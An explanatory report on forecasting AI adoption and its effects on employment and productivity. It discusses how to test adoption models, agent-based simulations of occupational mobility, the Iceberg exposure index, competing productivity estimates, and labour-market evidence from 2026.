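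The best evidence for a policy comparison is a test of how firms respond, using a past price change or a trial that gives a discount to randomly chosen firms. If no such test exists, the modeller can at least repeat the comparison with every set of parameters that fits the data about equally well. If the same policy comes out best each time, the ranking doesn't depend on which set is right, though it could still depend on a model rule used in every run.

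### A test for a model of AI adoption

A practical test could use the Census Bureau's sector figures, since the national total provides only one outcome per date. The modeller would forecast the share of firms in each sector that answer yes to the AI question, using the October 2026 wording and the first published figures. A sector's results can jump by several points within weeks, so it is better to forecast the average of several consecutive surveys.

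The modeller would freeze the model at the end of 2026 and publish forecasts for June and December 2027, each with a 90% range. An earlier cut-off, such as April 2026, is useful for practice but can't replace this test, because the modeller can try many versions against results that are already known. If ten worthless versions each have an independent one-in-five chance of beating a rival by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If a language model makes the firms' decisions, its training data may also include the results, so only a forecast of the real future avoids this leak.

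The simulation would be tested against a forecast of no change, a straight line, a logistic curve, a fitted Bass model and, for June, firms' own expectations for the next six months, which have so far been more accurate than a forecast of no change. All would use data from before the same cut-off. The modeller should name the main comparison in advance, because whichever forecast turns out most accurate will have been partly lucky. The logistic curve is a reasonable choice.

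With 20 sectors, the pass mark for each date could be:

- a mean absolute error at least 10% smaller than the main rival's
- a smaller error than the main rival's in at least 15 sectors
- an outcome inside the 90% range in at least 16 sectors.

The 10% is a judgement about how much improvement would justify the extra work. The other two numbers limit the role of luck. If the sectors were independent, a model no better than the simpler one would beat it in 15 or more only about 2% of the time, and a model with accurate ranges would fall short of 16 only about 4% of the time. But a price cut can affect every sector at once, which makes lucky passes and unlucky failures more common, so the model should have to pass on both dates.

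Passing the test would support using the simulation for forecasts up to a year ahead. It would provide little evidence about forecasts for 2033, because very different adoption ceilings can fit the same early data. If the simulation fails on average error but its ranges are accurate, the forecaster can publish the simpler model's central forecast and use the simulation to study how uncertain that forecast is.

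## Forecasting effects on jobs and output

Even an accurate forecast of adoption doesn't show how many jobs AI will remove or how much more an economy will produce. Suppose a bank adopts AI that drafts loan reports, so its analysts finish sooner. The bank can employ fewer analysts or have the same number write more reports. If cheaper loans attract more customers, it may still need all its analysts. Analysts who lose their jobs need openings elsewhere that they can fill. A forecast of unemployment needs an assumption about each of these steps.

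### How uncertainty multiplies

The next table follows an imaginary economy with a million workers through the steps. All the values are invented.

| Step | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in firms that use AI | 30% | 60% |
| Working time that AI saves in these firms | 5% | 15% |
| Saved time that firms turn into job cuts | 25% | 50% |
| New openings for every 100 jobs cut, as prices fall and demand grows | 90 | 60 |
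| Openings that the displaced workers can fill | 90% | 50% |
| Workers left without a job | About 700 | 31,500 |

In the mild case, AI saves as much time as 15,000 workers put in, and firms cut 3,750 jobs. For every 100 people who lose their jobs, there are 90 openings, and they can fill 81 of them. That leaves 19%, or about 700 people, without a new job.

Each assumption differs by at most a factor of three between the two cases, but the results differ by a factor of 44. The assumptions are unlikely to all be at their worst values at once. If they were independent, and each pair of values marked a 90% range, the 90% range for the result would span a factor of about five. But they are probably not independent, because better AI would raise both adoption and the time AI saves.

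### Workers moving between occupations

Most of the agent-based work concerns the last step, in which workers look for new jobs. *Occupational mobility and automation* (Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) simulated the American labour market as a network of 464 occupations, with links showing how often people moved from one to another between 2010 and 2017.

In each round, some workers lose their jobs and some vacancies open. Every unemployed worker applies for one vacancy, and each vacancy with applicants hires one of them at random. The probability that a worker applies to a given occupation is

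probability = (V × M) / (sum of V × M over all occupations)

where V is the number of vacancies in that occupation and M is how often people have moved there from the worker's own. Suppose clerks who change occupation have gone into sales twice as often as into driving. If sales has 100 vacancies and driving has 400, the products are 200 and 400, so twice as many of them now apply for driving jobs.

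Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues imposed automation on the model as a shock rather than using the model to predict it. They took the shock from a study by Frey and Osborne, in which experts judged whether 70 occupations could be automated and a machine learning program extended their answers to 702. The study estimated the probability that a whole occupation is technically automatable, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used this number as the share of the occupation's work that disappears, a simplification they acknowledge. They spread the shock over 30 years, with most of the change in about ten.

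They also assumed that everyone works shorter hours, so the total number of jobs stays the same. An earlier version of the study, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), gives the calculation. If two occupations have 100 workers each, and automation removes 80% of the work in the first and 20% in the second, the remaining work would occupy 20 and 80 people at the original hours, half the original total. If everyone works half as long, there are still 200 jobs, 40 in the first occupation and 160 in the second, so 60 people have to move from the first to the second.

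| | Before the shock | At the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, with observed links between occupations | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Unemployment, if anyone could move to any occupation | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Unemployed for more than 27 weeks, with observed links | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Unemployment rises by 1.4 percentage points even though there is no net loss of jobs, then falls back to 5.1% in the long run. Without barriers between occupations, it rises by only 0.6 points.

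A second shock, based on another study's scores for how well machine learning suits each occupation, caused no noticeable change in total unemployment. Those scores are similar across occupations. In the example above, if automation removed 50% of the work in both occupations, each would keep its 100 jobs and nobody would have to move. The forecast therefore depends on how unevenly automation affects occupations, and the two studies disagree about that.

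In the model, dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same automation score, 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose work is hard to automate, because displaced workers from other occupations compete for their jobs.

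The evidence for the model is weaker than its detail suggests. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calibrated it to the relationship between unemployment and vacancies from 2008 to 2018, and it reproduces that relationship well, though they recognise that this may be overfitting. A different calibration changed the exact figures but not the overall pattern. The earlier version reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and observed moves between occupations, but the observed moves were an input to the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model can predict who becomes unemployed after a wave of automation. The model also leaves out wages and assumes that people can take a job anywhere in the country.

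Later data support the idea of bottlenecks. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) followed American workers in shrinking occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Those who moved were 5.2 times as likely to enter another shrinking occupation as a growing one, and nearly 70% moved sideways or down. This fits the model, in which workers get trapped among similar occupations, but it doesn't test the unemployment forecast.

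### What the Iceberg Index measures

Project Iceberg, described in *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), works on a much larger scale. It represents 151 million American workers as agents, each with an occupation, a set of skills and a location in one of about 3,000 counties. It also catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools. A language model inferred which skills each tool can perform, and people reviewed the results.

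The Iceberg Index is the share of wages that pays for skills AI tools can technically perform. For the United States it is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. If an occupation pays $50,000 a year and tools can perform skills that account for 12% of its value, $6,000 of each salary counts as exposed. The index is the same whether the employer cuts one job in eight, gives everyone other work or doesn't buy the tools.

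The index covers only part of the second step in the earlier table. It counts a skill as exposed if AI has performed it in at least one setting, on the assumption that the ability carries over to others. Chopra and colleagues therefore describe it as the maximum technical exposure. They state that it does not predict job losses, when firms will adopt AI, or the net effect on employment.

The 11.7% is a weighted sum over skills and occupations. It doesn't come from simulating how workers and firms respond to AI, and the paper leaves simulations of adoption to future work. The figure is therefore not a forecast, although the millions of agents help to show where exposure is.

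Chopra and colleagues checked a narrower measure, the Surface Index, against use of the AI model Claude. The index covers only computing and technology jobs and stands at 2.2%. They sorted the states into three groups by each measure, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. This is reasonable evidence about where people in technology jobs use AI, but it provides little evidence about the other 9.5 percentage points of the broader measure, which come mostly from administrative, financial and professional work.

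Readers can easily mistake exposure for job loss. Fortune (2025) covered the index under the headline that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce, although the article notes that the index isn't designed to forecast layoffs. According to the MIT Media Lab, Tennessee has adopted the index to monitor AI's impact on its workforce. The state scores 1.3% on the Surface Index and 11.6% on the full index. It could reasonably use that result to decide which office workers to survey, but it would need all the other steps as well to budget for unemployment benefits.

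### Labour-market simulations from 2026

Whether cheaper production saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a product by 10%, labour is the only cost, and the price falls by the same 10%. If the price elasticity of demand is e, employment becomes

0.9 × 0.9^(−e)

times its old level. With e = 0.5 it falls by 5%, and with e = 1.5 it rises by 5%.

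*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) includes this mechanism in an agent-based model with 300 human workers and 25 firms. AI systems enter as job applicants, apply to several firms each round, and cost 70% of a human wage in the main runs. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, open new positions when these look profitable, and dismiss people when the savings cover the cost of firing them.

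| Elasticity of demand | Effect of AI on unemployment, in points |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | +7.2 |
| 2 | +4.1 |
| 4 | +0.7 |
| 8 | +0.3 |

Demand for the firms' products thus explains nearly all of the difference between a severe effect and almost none. When AI cost as much as a human, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points, compared with 4.1 when AI was cheap. Cheap AI had led firms to expand, and some of the new positions went to people. Without that expansion, AI applicants filled many of the existing openings because they could apply without the delays of a human job search.

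Fofanah presents these results as a mechanism, not as estimates for a real market. The model fixes wages, has a practically unlimited supply of AI applicants, and has unemployment of about 28% before AI arrives. It shows that AI can reduce employment without layoffs, so forecasters who check a model only against layoffs could miss most of the effect.

In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated pay among 1,000 workers with ages, occupations and wages based on Chinese statistics. In each yearly round, a language model determined whether each worker learned new skills, changed occupation, stayed put or left work. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths kept widening, and subsidies for training low-paid workers narrowed it somewhat.

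The result held with other language models, but changing the model doesn't test the numbers in the written rules, which probably produce much of the result. Under these rules, a worker who successfully learns new skills earns 21% more a year later, while one who stays in a highly exposed job earns 25% less. The rules also give workers in highly exposed jobs a 54% probability of changing occupation or leaving work. That number comes from an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs at risk over several decades, which doesn't measure how likely a worker is to do either in a given year.

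*Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) varies how easily workers can change industry. Digital industries attract labour, but mismatches between industries remain, and in India they are noticeable even when workers move rapidly. The study measures these mismatches as a share of initial employment, so they show pressure to move and are not forecasts of unemployment.

Simulations in which language models play workers can be very large. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, describes one with 8.4 million agents representing New York City. The researchers checked the simulation's totals against census and labour statistics. The paper still recommends such simulations mainly for generating and testing hypotheses, because of the language models' biases.

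### Why productivity estimates differ

Most estimates of AI's effect on output come from short calculations without simulated agents. Cette and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 0.1% a year (the economist Daron Acemoglu), 1.5% (Aghion and Bunel) and 2.5% (McKinsey). After ten years, an economy would be about 1% more productive under the lowest forecast and about 28% more productive under the highest.

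Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers. AI can affect about 20% of work, and about 23% of that is profitable to automate within ten years. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour makes up about 53% of their total cost:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

Acemoglu's estimate is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. If AI could affect half of all work, half of that were profitable to automate and the saving were 50%, the gain would be ten times as large. Acemoglu assumes a saving of 27%, based on studies of early chatbots. Today's models far surpass those chatbots, so his estimate now looks low.

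The larger estimates also include more sources of growth. Aghion and Bunel base theirs partly on the growth that followed electricity and computers, which includes gains from new products and reorganised firms as well as from doing existing tasks more cheaply. McKinsey's 2023 report attributes only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to generative AI. Its much higher figures include other automation technologies and assume that workers use the time they save productively. They also refer to output per hour of work, whereas Acemoglu's estimate refers to output per unit of labour and capital combined.

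Delays in moving between jobs could cancel part of the gain. In the simulation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the share of people in work falls by up to about 1.5%, more than twice the gain Acemoglu estimates for a whole decade. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the two studies assume very different amounts of automation. But a productivity estimate that assumes everyone soon finds new work leaves out this loss of employment.

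### Effects by late 2026

Most firms had seen little effect from AI by the beginning of 2026. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

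The executives forecast a productivity gain of almost 0.5% a year, which is between the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel. Executives know their own employment plans better, but neither group can easily see jobs that lower prices may create at other firms. These forecasts have no track record, unlike the firms' six-month forecasts of their own AI use.

Productivity gains from AI might come late. *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Technology Policy Institute researchers, describes a study in which American industrial firms at first became less productive after adopting AI and gained only later. A model calibrated to the first years after adoption could therefore get even the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

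Evidence on jobs from later in 2026 is mixed:

| Source | Group | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, May 2026 | US job advertisements | Little sign of a decline for jobs exposed to AI |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, summer 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Yale Budget Lab, October 2026 | US employment | No clear link with AI use |
| DEWR | Australian occupations, November 2022 to February 2026 | Growth of 5.6% in the most exposed fifth and 9.5% in the least exposed |
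| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 | US white-collar jobs | 1.5 million fewer than the pre-pandemic trend implies |

The Technology Policy Institute also summarises the New York Fed's result, and EconoTimes reports Yale's in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree, and found no significant relative rise either.

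*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) finds no significant effect of generative AI on employment growth in 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025, but this doesn't mean that there is none. The central estimate is slightly negative, and the 95% range runs from an effect three times as negative to a slightly positive one.

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the white-collar shortfall comes from slower hiring, not layoffs, similar to the hiring effect in Fofanah's model. But the 1.5 million estimate depends on extending the trend from 2005 to 2019, and they say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Young workers may be the first affected. Chopra and colleagues cite the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll data that found a 13% relative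 fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

The Australian employment department, DEWR, found no broad upheaval despite the slower growth in exposed occupations. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can also overstate the total job loss. Suppose one occupation of each kind has 100 workers, and five people move from the exposed occupation to the unexposed one. The gap in growth is ten percentage points, but total employment is unchanged. A forecaster who assumed that, without AI, the exposed occupation would have grown as much as the unexposed one would report a loss of ten jobs.

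### Where simulation helps

An agent-based model can track whether those five people find work, whom they compete with and which other occupations become crowded as a result. An exposure table treats each occupation separately, and a productivity estimate usually doesn't include individual workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also argues for considering a worker's possible moves along with the exposure of their current job.

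Agent-based models can help in planning retraining. In a model of an automation shock, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues added links between occupations that share work activities, connecting those where long-term unemployment rose to those where it fell. The extra links reduced the harm from automation. A government could use such a model to choose which courses to try first, although it would still need a trial to learn whether employers hire the people who complete them.

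The total effect on employment depends much more on what the modeller assumes about new work. In the example with two occupations, automation removes half of all work, and the number of jobs stays at 200 only because everyone works half as long. If hours stayed the same and no new work appeared, there would be 100 jobs for the same 200 workers, and unemployment would be 50% even though the network had not changed. Shorter hours might require a change in policy, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast how many new tasks AI will create.

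The occupations themselves may also change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that employers mostly shift hiring between occupations but also substantially rewrite the tasks within jobs. A network built from job moves from 2010 to 2017 can't represent an occupation whose work has since changed, or one that did not exist then.

The timing of the shock is another assumption. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found their results fairly robust to reasonable changes in its speed, but a shock that took two years instead of ten would give people much less time to retire, retrain or move. An adoption model could supply the timing, but its errors would carry over into the forecast.

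Forecasters could already test the part of the model that covers workers' moves. They would keep the network and parameters from before 2019, enter the changes in demand for each occupation since 2022, and predict which occupations saw the largest rise in long-term unemployment. They should compare the network's accuracy with that of a simple rule that ranks occupations by their own fall in demand. If the network isn't more accurate, its results for childcare workers and dispatchers are a poor basis for deciding whom to retrain.
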